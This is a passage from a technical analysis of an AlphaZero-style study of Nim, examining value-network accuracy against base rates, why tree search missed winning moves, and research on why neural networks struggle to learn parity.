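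A more serious limitation is that the policy figures for Nim measure only the network's predictions and leave out the search. An expert player finds the best move, and the player here is the network and the search together. With 50 simulations per move on a small board, the full program probably chooses better than its network does alone. *Road to Perfection* (2022) treated the two separately in chess, where exact solutions exist for endgames with up to seven pieces. It used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style, to examine how well stronger and weaker networks predict perfect play and how much the search improves on their predictions.

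### How often the value network picked the winner

The value network's answer counted as correct if its output was positive in a winning position or negative in a losing one, however small. On five heaps, Zhou and Riis tested all 3,840 positions, and accuracy rose steadily to 90 percent by 500 iterations. For the larger boards, they tested 10,000 positions chosen at random. Accuracy passed 60 percent on six heaps and fluctuated near 50 percent on seven. The sampling error for that many positions is only about one percentage point.

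Zhou and Riis took 50 percent as the score for guessing. Tossing a coin at every position would score about that, but always answering "win" can score far more.

We can find the exact scores for the larger boards by counting losing positions column by column. The first three heaps have 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 arrangements. For any sizes of the other heaps, exactly one size of the fourth heap, from 0 to 7, makes the ones, twos and fours columns even. That leaves the eights column, which on five heaps is even only when the fifth heap is below eight. The fifth heap therefore has eight possible sizes, which gives 48 × 8 = 384 losing positions, the number found earlier.

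With more heaps, an even number of the large heaps must hold eight or more. On six heaps, the fifth and sixth can both hold fewer than eight in 8 × 8 = 64 ways and both hold eight or more in 2 × 4 = 8 ways. That makes 72 ways in total, which gives 48 × 72 = 3,456. The same reasoning for seven heaps gives 48 × 864 = 41,472.

| Heaps | Losing positions | All positions | Share losing | Score for always answering "win" | Reported value accuracy |
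|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 384 | 3,840 | 10% | 90% | about 90% |
| 6 | 3,456 | 46,080 | 7.5% | 92.5% | above 60% |
| 7 | 41,472 | 645,120 | 6.4% | 93.6% | near 50% |

The reported accuracy on five heaps is therefore what a network would score if it had learned only to answer "win". A good network that is right in 90 percent of winning positions and 90 percent of losing ones would get the same score. It would be right about roughly 3,110 of the wins and 346 of the losses, or 3,456 of the 3,840 positions. Reporting accuracy separately for winning and losing positions would have distinguished the two cases.

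The meaning of the other two figures depends on whether the samples contained equal numbers of winning and losing positions. Neither the preprint nor the code description states this.

If the samples were unbalanced, as a plain random draw from the whole board would be, the networks for six and seven heaps did much worse than they would have by giving the same answer for every position. An accuracy of 50 percent on seven heaps would then mean that the network recognised between 47 and 53 percent of the winning positions. Losing positions are so rare that we could infer almost nothing about its accuracy on them. The network can't have given the same answer everywhere, since that would score 93.6 or 6.4 percent, so its output must have changed sign from one position to another without tracking the real winner.

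If the samples for six and seven heaps were balanced between wins and losses, a constant answer would score 50 percent, and Zhou and Riis were right to see a weak signal on six heaps and none on seven. But the five-heap test covered every position on the board, and 90 percent of those are wins. Unless they gave the losing positions extra weight, always answering "win" would score 90 percent on that test, so its result can't be compared directly with the other two. The apparent fall from 90 to 60 to 50 percent would then be partly due to the change of test.

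On either reading, the seven-heap value network could not usefully predict who was winning. It is less clear whether the five-heap network had learned anything, but its policy result is better evidence that it had, because giving the same answer every time is a poor way to choose moves.

A network can do worse than always answering "win", even though most positions are wins, because self-play does not sample positions evenly. The winner and the loser of a game take alternate turns, so about half of the training labels are −1, whatever the share of losing positions on the board. A value network that cannot tell winning positions from losing ones minimizes its average squared error by giving an output close to zero for all of them, and small random differences then decide the sign. The mismatch persists even with perfect play, because one player then faces only winning positions and the other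 only losing ones. Half of the positions they meet are therefore losing, compared with 6 to 10 percent of all positions on the board.

### Training errors that fell anyway

Zhou and Riis also tracked the two parts of the training loss. Both fell during training, so the networks were fitting their targets increasingly well. But these targets come from the program's own games and searches, not from the nim-sum, so a network can match them closely and still give wrong outputs for Nim positions.

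For example, suppose a program always plays b1 from [2,1,1] instead of the winning a2, leaving [2,0,1], and its opponent replies a1. Two single counters remain, and the program loses. Each such game labels [2,1,1] as −1. A value network that learns to output −1 there has no training error on the position, even though the position is a win. Search would soon reveal the mistake on a board this small, but on a large board it may never go deep enough to do so.

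The policy network's targets have a similar weakness. These targets are the search's visit frequencies, which largely reflect the network's own priors when the value estimates don't distinguish between moves. A network can therefore match its targets closely without getting better at choosing winning moves.

In its announcement of the study, Queen Mary University of London warned that a system can do well in common cases and remain brittle in rare but important ones. The warning describes the champion on the board with one heap of two, but it fits the seven-heap program less well, because that program's network could not pick out a winning move even in the starting position, which came up in every game it had played.

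## Why more search did not find the winning move

A long search might still make up for a poor policy network. To test this, Zhou and Riis recorded the network's priors and values for individual positions and ran the search for up to 4,194,304 simulations. That is about 84,000 times the 50 simulations per move that the five-heap program used in training.

### Nine visits out of four million

One of the test positions is [1,3,5,5,9], which arises on the five-heap board if the first player opens by taking two counters from the fourth heap. The two heaps of five cancel, and 1 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 9 = 11. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column, so the only winning move is e7, which reduces that heap to 9 ⊕ 11 = 2. The policy network instead put 97.4 percent of its probability on e8, which takes one more counter and leaves [1,3,5,5,1]. The opponent then wins by taking the whole heap of three, which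 leaves two matching pairs.

The search did not correct the mistake. The only winning move, e7, had one visit at first and about nine after 4,194,304 simulations, by which point its share of the visits had fallen to 0.00021 percent. All the other simulations went to losing moves.

Nine visits are too few to show that e7 wins. The first visit evaluates the position after the move, [1,3,5,5,2], and each later visit adds at most one new position below it. The opponent has 16 possible replies, so the search left at least half of them untried.

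The exploration term in the selection formula, c × P × √N / (1 + n), explains why e7 got so few visits. Here P is the move's prior, N the total number of simulations and n the visits to the move. If a move's average is worse than the favourite's by some gap, the search returns to it only when the exploration term makes up the difference. The number of visits therefore stays near c × P × √N divided by the gap. (The favourite has an exploration term too, but after millions of visits it is negligible.)

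At 4,194,304 simulations, √N is 2,048 and the growing constant c has reached about 5.6, so c × √N is about 11,500. Since e7 had only nine visits, its prior must have been less than a thousandth of the gap in value. Values run from −1 to 1, so the gap is at most 2 and the prior was at most about 0.17 percent.

The table shows how slowly the visits accumulate when the gap stays at 1. One column uses an invented prior of 0.08 percent, and the other gives each of the 23 legal moves an equal prior. Both columns include one early visit.

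| Simulations | c × √N | Visits to e7 with a prior of 0.08% | Visits to e7 with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 65,536 | 440 | 1 | 19 |
| 4,194,304 | 11,500 | 9 | 500 |

With its small prior, e7 gets its second visit after about half a million simulations and its hundredth after about 180 million. If the network had given every move the same prior, the search would have had more than fifty times as many chances to update its estimate of e7's value.

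A prior this small almost never leads to a visit in a short search, so the early visit needs a separate explanation. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes AlphaZero's search as starting every untried move with an average value of zero. If the Nim program does the same, an untried move looks better than the favourite once the favourite's average drops below zero, even if the untried move has a tiny prior. The search would then try e7 once. If the value network wrongly rated [1,3,5,5,2] as good for the opponent, e7's average would become negative and the search would favour other moves.

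The visit count does not show whether the search rated e8 as a loss. A gap of 1 with a prior of 0.08 percent gives nine visits, as does a gap of 0.01 with a prior of 0.0008 percent. In the second case, the search would rate both moves as almost certain losses, which is correct for e8 but wrong for e7.

Frankston and Howard illustrate the same behaviour with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, and the search starts with equal priors. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This is sensible when the machine really is worse, but the formula treats a good move with a bad early evaluation the same way, because its only measure of a move's quality is the average result.

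According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), AlphaZero's visit counts approximate a compromise between the estimated values and the prior. In the version of the formula that Frankston and Howard use, the prior's weight in this compromise is c/√N, which falls to about 0.003 after four million simulations, so the visits by then mostly follow the values. The prior hurt the search indirectly, by keeping it from collecting enough evaluations below e7 to correct that move's value.

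### A position where the search succeeded

On the six-heap board, Zhou and Riis tested [1,3,3,5,4,10]. The two heaps of three cancel and 1 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 4 = 0, so the nim-sum is 10. The only winning move is f10, which removes the last heap. As the search grew longer, f10's share rose from 0.29 percent to 53.7 percent and then 99.1 percent.

The selection formula produces this pattern when a neglected move's average overtakes the others. Either a few more evaluations raise the average for f10, or the averages of the favoured moves fall as the search finds good replies to them. Once f10 has the highest average, the formula selects it without a large exploration term, and almost every further simulation goes to it. The 53.7 percent still reflects the simulations that the search spent on losing moves before the change. In a longer search, those early simulations make up less than 1 percent of the total.

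The two winning moves, e7 and f10, leave very similar games. Each leaves 16 counters, in an equal pair and three heaps that cancel: 5, 5 and 1, 2, 3 after e7, and 3, 3 and 1, 4, 5 after f10. Players can reach 864 boards from the position after e7 and 960 from the position after f10, counting the position itself in each case. The different search results probably come from the priors and values that the two networks supplied, rather than from the amount of play left to examine.

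The five-heap network failed here, although it was the more accurate of the two overall. It gave a losing move a probability of 97.4 percent, which hindered the search more than a weaker preference would have. Two positions are too few to show how often a long search corrects either program's error, and the study does not report how often the full search succeeds across positions on a board.

### The seven-heap opening

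In the position [1,3,5,7,9,11,13], the policy network's priors were nearly uniform, at about 2 percent for each of the 49 moves, and the value estimates were near zero, so the search did not have to overcome a strong bias toward a wrong move.

The nim-sum of this position is 15, and three heaps have a 1 in the eights column. The winning moves are therefore e3, which reduces the heap of 9 to 6, f7, which reduces 11 to 4, and g11, which reduces 13 to 2. The January 2026 preprint instead lists e7 as a winning move, but e7 leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses to c4, d4 or g4. It may be a misprint for f7.

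The preprint names b2 as the winning move in the six-heap opening, [1,3,5,7,9,11], but d2 and f2 also win, since the nim-sum is 2 and the heaps of 3, 7 and 11 all have a 1 in the twos column. These corrections affect how the visit counts should be read, since on seven heaps visits to e3, not e7, are a success. The corrections don't change the finding about seven heaps, because nearly uniform priors favour none of the moves, winning or losing.

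Each winning move on seven heaps had a prior more than ten times the highest that e7 could have had in [1,3,5,5,9], so the search would not have overlooked it. But the search had no reliable sign of which moves were good. If every value were zero, it would divide its simulations evenly, and four million simulations would cover roughly all four-move lines of play. Random games last about 16 moves, so nearly all the values in the search would still be the network's estimates.

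In practice the values differ slightly, and the search follows those differences. With the 100 simulations used in training, the exploration term for an untried move is at most about 0.25 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.05, so a meaningless difference of a few hundredths between two values is enough to decide which move gets more visits. The policy network trains on those visits and so learns to copy the value network's random errors.

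Zhou and Riis reported that the seven-heap program could not find winning moves even with millions of simulations. They described this as a failure of learned guidance rather than calculation.

### Solving the board backwards

That description is only partly right, since a different calculation solves all three boards without any guidance. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a losing position, and losing if none does. A program can therefore start from the empty board, which is losing, and label the other positions in order of the number of counters. When it reaches a position, it has already labelled every position that a move could lead to.

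On the five-heap board, the program labels each of the 3,840 positions once. The average position has 12.5 legal moves, so the program checks at most 48,000 moves. The maximum is 829,440 moves on six heaps and about 15.8 million on seven, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. The program produces an exact label for every position and a complete list of winning moves.

By comparison, only 2,880 positions can occur from [1,3,5,5,9], including the starting one. The search from there still missed the winning move, even though it ran more than 1,400 simulations per possible position.

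Search wastes some of its effort because a plain search tree stores the same board separately for each sequence of moves that leads to it. The search may therefore have to compute the value of one position many times, while solving the game backward from the end labels each position only once.

Averaging can also make a losing move look good. In the backward method, a move loses if the opponent has even one winning reply. After e8 the opponent can win with b3, so e8 loses, whatever the other 14 replies lead to. If the search instead divides its visits equally among the 15 replies and scores each one correctly, with 1 for each of the other 14 and −1 for b3, the average for e8 is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. The search will visit b3 more often once its results show that b3 is good for the opponent, but the old results stay in the average. If 1,000 simulations have already returned 1, it takes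 another 1,000 returning −1 to bring the average down to zero.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, studied this problem in UCT, an older form of tree search whose selection formula has no learned prior. They built artificial game trees with a known winning strategy and varied the depth of its critical moves. The time UCT needed grew exponentially with that depth, and averaging made UCT slow to recover from early bad choices.

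Ramanujan and colleagues also compared UCT with minimax, which examines every move to a fixed depth and assumes that each side picks its best option. In chess games played without any chess knowledge, UCT scored between 74 and 96 percent against minimax searches of similar size. When both used the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess, UCT with 50,000 simulations was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep, counting each player's move separately. They attributed much of UCT's weakness to short winning sequences that a selective search can miss. Zhou and Riis found a more recent example, a forced checkmate that Leela Chess Zero missed after searching more than a million positions.

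Solving Nim exhaustively becomes impractical as heaps are added. In the same series of boards, ten heaps have about 3.7 billion positions and twenty have about 2.6 × 10²⁴. Bouton's rule works as easily for twenty heaps as for five, but a program that doesn't know the rule would need good guidance from a network to judge positions it can't play out. The boards in the study were small enough to solve exhaustively, but the search used there still depended on the network's guidance.

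### What the long-run guarantee promises

If an AlphaZero-style tree search visits a position infinitely often, it also tries every available move with a positive prior infinitely often. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states this guarantee for a geometry solver with the same kind of selection formula as AlphaZero. It holds because the exploration term of a neglected move keeps growing until it exceeds any gap in value. A softmax gives every legal move a positive prior, unless the prior is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

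The nine visits to e7 are consistent with this guarantee. It doesn't limit how long the wait for the next visit can be, or ensure that a good move will ever receive most of the visits. A move can be tried infinitely often while its share of the search shrinks towards zero, as happens to the worse slot machine.

In a finite game such as Nim, the search plausibly settles on the best move eventually, since every line ends within a known number of moves and the real results must at some point replace the network's estimates. Proving this is harder than it looks. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) pointed out that the original 2006 argument for UCT relied on a statistical assumption that is unlikely to hold in general. Even a sound proof that the search eventually succeeds would not establish how many simulations a given position needs.

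That number can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this for UCT with a simple tree in which the player stops or continues at each step. With 20 steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to zero. Continuing to the end gives 1. Each step along the best path therefore makes it look worse, until the search reaches the end.

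*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repaired an oversight in the earlier proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's selection formula. With equal priors, 20 steps and an exploration constant of 4, the search needs more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to first reach the best outcome. A complete tree of that depth, with two choices at every step, has only about two million positions, so a breadth-first search, which examines the tree level by level, could go through all of them. The number of simulations needed grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that depth appears in the exponent of an exponent.

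The difficulty comes more from this way of searching than from the tree. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) analysed a different algorithm on the same example, also with misleading rewards along the way. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, that algorithm needed only about the square root of the time breadth-first search would take.

Coquelin and Munos designed their tree to mislead the search at every step, so its numbers are a worst case and don't predict results for Nim. In Nim, the misleading values come from the network and vary between positions, which is why a long search could recover in [1,3,3,5,4,10] but still fail in [1,3,5,5,9].

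## Why neural networks find parity difficult to learn

To guide the search on seven heaps, the network would have had to compute several parities correctly at once. A network can fail to do this in three ways. There may be no setting of its weights that computes parity. Such a setting may exist, but training may not find it. Or training may find it when the labels are correct, but not when some of them are wrong, as they are in self-play. Researchers have mostly studied these cases on plain strings of bits, where they can control the data.

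### Networks that can compute parity

A network that reads bits one at a time needs only a two-state memory to compute parity. The memory starts at "even", switches at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. For the string 1011, it goes to odd, odd, even and odd, so the string has an odd number of 1s. This rule is exact for strings of any length, and an LSTM can implement it.

A longer version of the rule evaluates whole Nim positions by storing the size of the current heap and the nim-sum of the heaps before it. Each counter adds one to the size. At each separator, the rule combines the size with the nim-sum and resets the size to zero. On the seven-heap board, the size has at most 14 values and the nim-sum 16, so there are at most 224 combinations, which take less than eight bits to store. The LSTM in the Nim study has a memory of 128 numbers, so it probably did not fail for lack of memory.

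A network that takes in all the bits at once can represent parity too. Its basic part is often a ReLU unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Parity depends only on the number of 1s, so a few such units can produce an output that zigzags as that number grows. If s is the number of 1s among three bits, the formula

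output = ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + 2 × ReLU(s − 2)

gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each further bit requires one more unit. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a similar construction that computes the parity of any k bits with k + 1 units and weights of modest size.

Zhou and Riis use an LSTM, which can represent parity but has to be trained to find the right weights, and that is the obstacle. Their term for the difficulty in Nim, "representational bottleneck", is therefore misleading for their own network, though theorems about shallow circuits do show that some other kinds of network are limited at Nim.

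### Statistical neutrality

Most patterns that networks learn show up in part of the input. Parity does not, as we can see by listing all 16 strings of four bits and hiding the last bit:

| Visible bits | Parity if the hidden bit is 0 | Parity if the hidden bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | even | odd |
| 001 | odd | even |
| 010 | odd | even |
| 011 | even | odd |
| 100 | odd | even |
| 101 | even | odd |
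| 110 | even | odd |
| 111 | odd | even |

Every row contains one "even" and one "odd". If all 16 strings are equally likely, someone who knows only one, two or three of the bits can guess the parity no better than by tossing a coin. Zhou and Riis call this property statistical neutrality, citing a 1996 paper by Thornton.

A majority vote among five bits can often be predicted from four of them. Those four settle the result in 10 of their 16 arrangements and tie in the other six, so the best guess is right 81 percent of the time. A learner can start from this partial evidence and improve. With parity, its guesses are no better than chance until it accounts for every bit that matters.

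Zhou and Riis draw the same contrast between chess and impartial games. If a sheet of paper covers one corner of a chessboard and White is a rook ahead on the rest, White is probably still winning. The covered corner could hide a checkmate, but on average the visible part is good evidence of who is winning. They argue that in an impartial game, covering a small part of the position can leave zero correlation between the visible part and the correct evaluation.

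How much a partly hidden Nim position reveals about the result depends on which heap is hidden. Suppose every position on the five-heap board is equally likely. If the largest heap is hidden, the chance of a loss is one in ten whatever the other heaps hold, so the visible heaps give no information about the result. If the smallest heap is hidden, it can hold only 0 or 1. In 80 percent of the arrangements of the other four heaps, their nim-sum is 2 or more, so the position must be a win. In the other 20 percent, a win and a loss are equally likely. Because a Nim evaluation combines several parities, a partial view reveals a little more than it would for a single parity.

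Zhou and Riis also describe parity as "non-associative", which could confuse readers who know some algebra. In mathematics, an operation is associative if the grouping makes no difference, and XOR is associative. For example, (1 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 0) are both 0. Zhou and Riis evidently use the word to describe statistical neutrality, meaning that a learner cannot pick up parity by associating features of a board with the results that usually go with them.

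### How little the gradient depends on the target

Neutrality alone does not prove that training must fail, because a network can combine bits in complicated ways. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) examined the gradient in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. The gradient is the list of numbers that training uses to adjust the weights. Each number is the rate at which the average error would change if one weight changed slightly.

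In the parity problem, someone picks a secret subset of the d bits in a string at random and labels each string by the parity of the bits in that subset. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, each defining a different target. The learner must find the right one from labelled strings, with every string equally likely.

The parities of any two different sets of bits are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the parity of bits 1 and 3 agree on exactly half of all strings, because they differ exactly when bits 2 and 3 differ. A learner that has identified all but one of the right bits therefore scores no better than one that has identified none.

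Next, take the gradient apart. Let p be the network's output, h the correct label (1 or −1) and gⱼ the rate at which p changes with weight j. For the squared error ½(p − h)², the gradient for weight j is

average of (p − h) × gⱼ = average of (p × gⱼ) − average of (h × gⱼ)

The averages run over all strings. The first term on the right does not involve the target, so all the gradient's information about the target is in the second term, which measures how strongly gⱼ correlates with h.

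But gⱼ cannot correlate strongly with many targets at once. The targets are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular directions. An arrow's squared components along perpendicular directions add up to no more than its squared length. Likewise, the squared correlations of gⱼ with the 2ᵈ targets add up to no more than the average of gⱼ² over the inputs. The squared correlation, averaged across the targets, is therefore at most the average of gⱼ² divided by 2ᵈ.

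Summing over all the weights gives the theorem that the variance of the gradient, as the target varies over all parities, is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² bounds the average squared length of the list of gⱼ values. The choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most about G/2^(d/2), the square root of that bound. This is G/32 for 10 bits, G/32,768 for 30 bits, and about G/17,000,000 for 48 bits, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Two networks with the same weights but different targets would therefore receive practically the same gradient.

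The bound does not depend on the design of the network, so adding layers or units does not avoid it. In an accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

The theorem has limits that matter for Nim. It concerns the exact average gradient, but networks usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches of examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the result does not prove that SGD cannot learn parity, since a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the target from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The theorem also depends on the target being chosen at random. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the problem is not difficult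 for a parity known in advance, and that an appropriate LSTM can solve the parity of all the bits.

### Fixed parities and starting weights

In Nim the target never changes. Its parities are also easy to locate in the input that Zhou and Riis used, if counters always disappear from the same end of a heap's row. A heap's ones digit is then the parity of all its marks. Its twos digit is the parity of the marks in places 2, 4, 6 and so on, its fours digit that of the marks in places 4, 8 and 12, and its eights digit is simply the mark in place 8. Taken across the board, each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of a fixed set of marks:

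| Digit of the nim-sum | Marks involved, five heaps | Marks involved, seven heaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 25 | 49 |
| Twos | 10 | 21 |
| Fours | 4 | 9 |
| Eights | 1 | 3 |

Shoshani and Shamir asked why networks have trouble learning even a fixed parity, such as that of all the bits. They noted that the answer must depend on the training method, since an "algorithm" that always returns that parity learns it trivially. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose starting weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Each training step follows the exact average gradient and adds a little random noise to the weights. All strings are again equally likely.

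In this network, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on how well the target correlates with whether the unit is switched on. A unit with equal weights switches on when enough of the bits are 1, which has a noticeable correlation with parity, about 0.06 for 49 bits and 0.03 for 200. With random weights, whether the unit switches on no longer depends only on how many bits are 1. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the average squared correlation is then less than 6 × e^(−k/4) for a parity of k bits, so a typical correlation is at most about 0.005 for 49 bits and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for 200. Such a gradient is negligible compared with the noise in each step, so the weights change at random. The network's performance stays exponentially close to that of a useless one unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k.

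The result describes what happens as k grows and gives little information about a board with 49 counters. For k = 49, the proof guarantees nothing after about 13 training steps. Its constants are probably loose, but the theorem alone cannot explain a failure at that size. The theorem also uses a simple correlation loss, which rewards outputs that have the same sign as the label. For the more usual squared error, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a single unit. They did not prove a result for SGD, but they conjectured that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

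How quickly a network learns parity depends heavily on its starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied a similar network and started every hidden weight at 1 or −1, chosen at random. If the bits are also written as 1 and −1, a unit's weighted sum determines how many bits match their weights. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the string, up to a sign fixed for each unit. With enough units, the network learned the parity of all d bits perfectly in a number of steps that grows polynomially with d. With Gaussian starting weights and everything else unchanged, it needed exponential time.

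| Result | Target | Inputs | Network and training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | A random one of all 2ᵈ parities | All strings equally likely | Any differentiable network, exact average gradient | The gradient barely depends on the target |
| Shoshani and Shamir | Any fixed parity of k bits | All strings equally likely | One hidden ReLU layer, Gaussian start, noisy steps | No useful learning without exponential resources in k |
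| Abbe and colleagues | The parity of all d bits | All strings equally likely | One hidden ReLU layer, start at 1 or −1 | Perfect accuracy in polynomially many steps |

None of these theorems covers the Nim program, which uses an LSTM and trains on positions from its own games. The marks on a Nim board are also not independent, since the fifth mark in a heap can be present only if the first four are. The 49 marks on the seven-heap board have 645,120 possible arrangements, about as many as 19 independent bits, whereas 49 independent bits have about 560 trillion.

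More recent work suggests that training gets stuck in nearly flat regions of the error surface rather than in spurious local minima, which are poor solutions that every small change makes worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) builds the parity of n bits from a tree of n − 1 small XOR units. This model has no spurious local minima, but from a half-learned state, every path that reduces the error has order at least n/2. With 20 bits, the error therefore falls at first in proportion to at least the tenth power of the distance moved, which is far too gentle a slope for ordinary training to follow.

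### Sparse parities and easier data

Networks do learn parity when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the parity of two, three or four secret bits in strings of up to 30 bits, with all strings equally likely. They tried 15 network configurations with many batch sizes, loss functions and kinds of starting weights. For every combination, SGD learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, given a suitable learning rate.

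The training curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights on the relevant bits. SGD amplifies this difference step by step, long before the accuracy improves. If the drops came from lucky guessing, some runs would have succeeded very early, but none did in a million trials. A flat curve, like the one for the seven-heap Nim program, therefore doesn't prove that a network has stopped learning. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on this work and relates a network's width to how precise its gradients must be.

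The number of examples needed rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. According to the known lower bounds summarised in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a method that relies on averages over the data needs on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples to learn a parity of k out of d bits. Leaving out constants, a parity over 50 bits would take 2,500 examples for k = 3 and about 6 million for k = 5. By this measure, the eights digit in seven-heap Nim, which involves three marks, would be feasible to learn, but the fours digit, which involves nine, would require far too many examples. The comparison is only rough because Nim boards are not random strings.

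Parity can be much easier to learn when 0s and 1s are not equally likely, because a single bit then gives evidence about the parity. Suppose that each of four bits is 1 only a tenth of the time. If the first bit is 1, the parity is odd with probability 76 percent, because the other three are probably all 0. If the first bit is 0, the probability is 24 percent. Gradient descent can learn from this difference.

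Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a network can exploit a bias of this kind. Half of their examples are uniformly random strings. In the other half, the relevant bits are all 1 or all −1, and because there is an odd number of them, each one equals the label. Across all the data, each relevant bit therefore matches the label 75 percent of the time, while each irrelevant bit matches it 50 percent of the time. A network with one hidden layer finds the relevant bits in its first training step and then learns the parity. No linear method of reasonable size can learn it from the same data. Daniely and Malach also trained a network to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits is odd or even. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy, while linear methods barely beat chance.

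Their theorem is limited because whoever builds the data must already know which bits matter. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, say such data has "leaky labels" and avoid it. They mix ordinary random strings with a small share of sparse strings, which contain few 1s, and the mixture does not depend on which bits matter. They use a curriculum, which presents easier examples first, to train the network on the sparse strings alone and then on the full mixture.

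With this curriculum, a network provably learns a parity of a fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the string. If sparse strings are rare enough and the parity has at least six bits, a network of similar size that receives the same data in random order is still close to guessing after that many steps. In experiments with 100-bit strings and a parity of five bits, the sparse strings had one 1 on average. The curriculum saved the most examples when 1 percent of the strings were sparse, but slowed training when half were. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) and *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) apply a curriculum to the computation instead of the data, training models through intermediate steps on the way to the parity.

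Self-play provides something like a curriculum without anyone designing it, since every game of Nim passes through boards with few counters left. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) makes this point and describes evidence that such data help an LSTM learn parity. In an exercise that OpenAI proposed, an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of exactly 50 bits but succeeded when the same number of strings varied in length from 1 to 50.

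### Learning parity from wrong labels

Wrong labels make parity harder for every known method, not only for neural networks. With correct labels, a conventional program can find a secret parity quickly by solving linear equations. If the string 1011 has the label "odd", then an odd number of the bits 1, 3 and 4 belong to the secret subset. A few more equations than there are bits are usually enough to identify the subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this example to distinguish clean parity from noisy parity, for which even the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm takes nearly exponential time. Each wrong label produces a false equation, and if 5 percent of labels are wrong, 49 equations are all true only about 8 percent of the time.

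Random label errors weaken the signal a network learns from. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong, the part of the average gradient that depends on the target is multiplied by 1 − 2r. When 45 percent of the labels are wrong, a tenth of that part is left, and averaging out the noise takes roughly 100 times as many examples as with correct labels. At 49 percent, it takes about 2,500 times as many.

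In 2023, Zhou and Riis tested how well an LSTM can learn parity. They generated strings of 0s, 1s and −1s using the method from PonderNet, an earlier DeepMind network. In each string, a random number of places, from one to the full length, are set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, so every batch mixes easy and hard strings. The label is the parity of the number of 1s. They trained a single-layer LSTM on lengths from 20 to 100, in batches of 128 strings and for up to 7.5 million steps, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a run as a success if its accuracy on test strings exceeded 95 percent.

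With correct labels, more of the runs failed as the strings grew longer, and the successful runs tended to take more steps. Zhou and Riis then added wrong labels in a way meant to imitate self-play, where labels improve as the player improves. The share of wrong labels starts at a chosen level r₀ and stays there while the network's accuracy x is 50 percent or less. Above that, it falls in a straight line:

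share of wrong labels = 2 × r₀ × (1 − x)

When r₀ is 45 percent, a network that has reached 75 percent accuracy trains on data in which 22.5 percent of the labels are wrong. At 95 percent accuracy, 4.5 percent of the labels are wrong.

At length 20, the LSTM still learned parity when 45 percent of the labels were wrong at the start. At length 100, it failed when more than about 5 percent were wrong. The Nim inputs contain 29 to 55 numbers, so they fall between these two lengths.

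The 2023 results give the highest noise level at which the LSTM passed 95 percent accuracy, but not the accuracy of the runs that fell short. They therefore don't show whether those runs dropped to random guessing, at 50 percent, or stalled at a higher level such as 80 percent. In their later study of Nim, Zhou and Riis nevertheless cite this work as showing that a modest rate of wrong labels can reduce parity learning to random guessing.

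Learning is easier in the simulation than in self-play in some respects. A full run uses 960 million strings, compared with roughly 800,000 positions in the seven-heap Nim training. The network also has to learn only one parity, while Nim requires four. Labels on early Nim positions can also be wrong 49 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of weak players.

Self-play has the advantage in how its errors are distributed. The formula for wrong labels doesn't depend on how hard a string is, so easy strings are mislabeled as often as hard ones. In self-play, errors are concentrated in early positions, so the later boards that a curriculum would start with have mostly correct labels.

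## Experiments that separate the network from the training method

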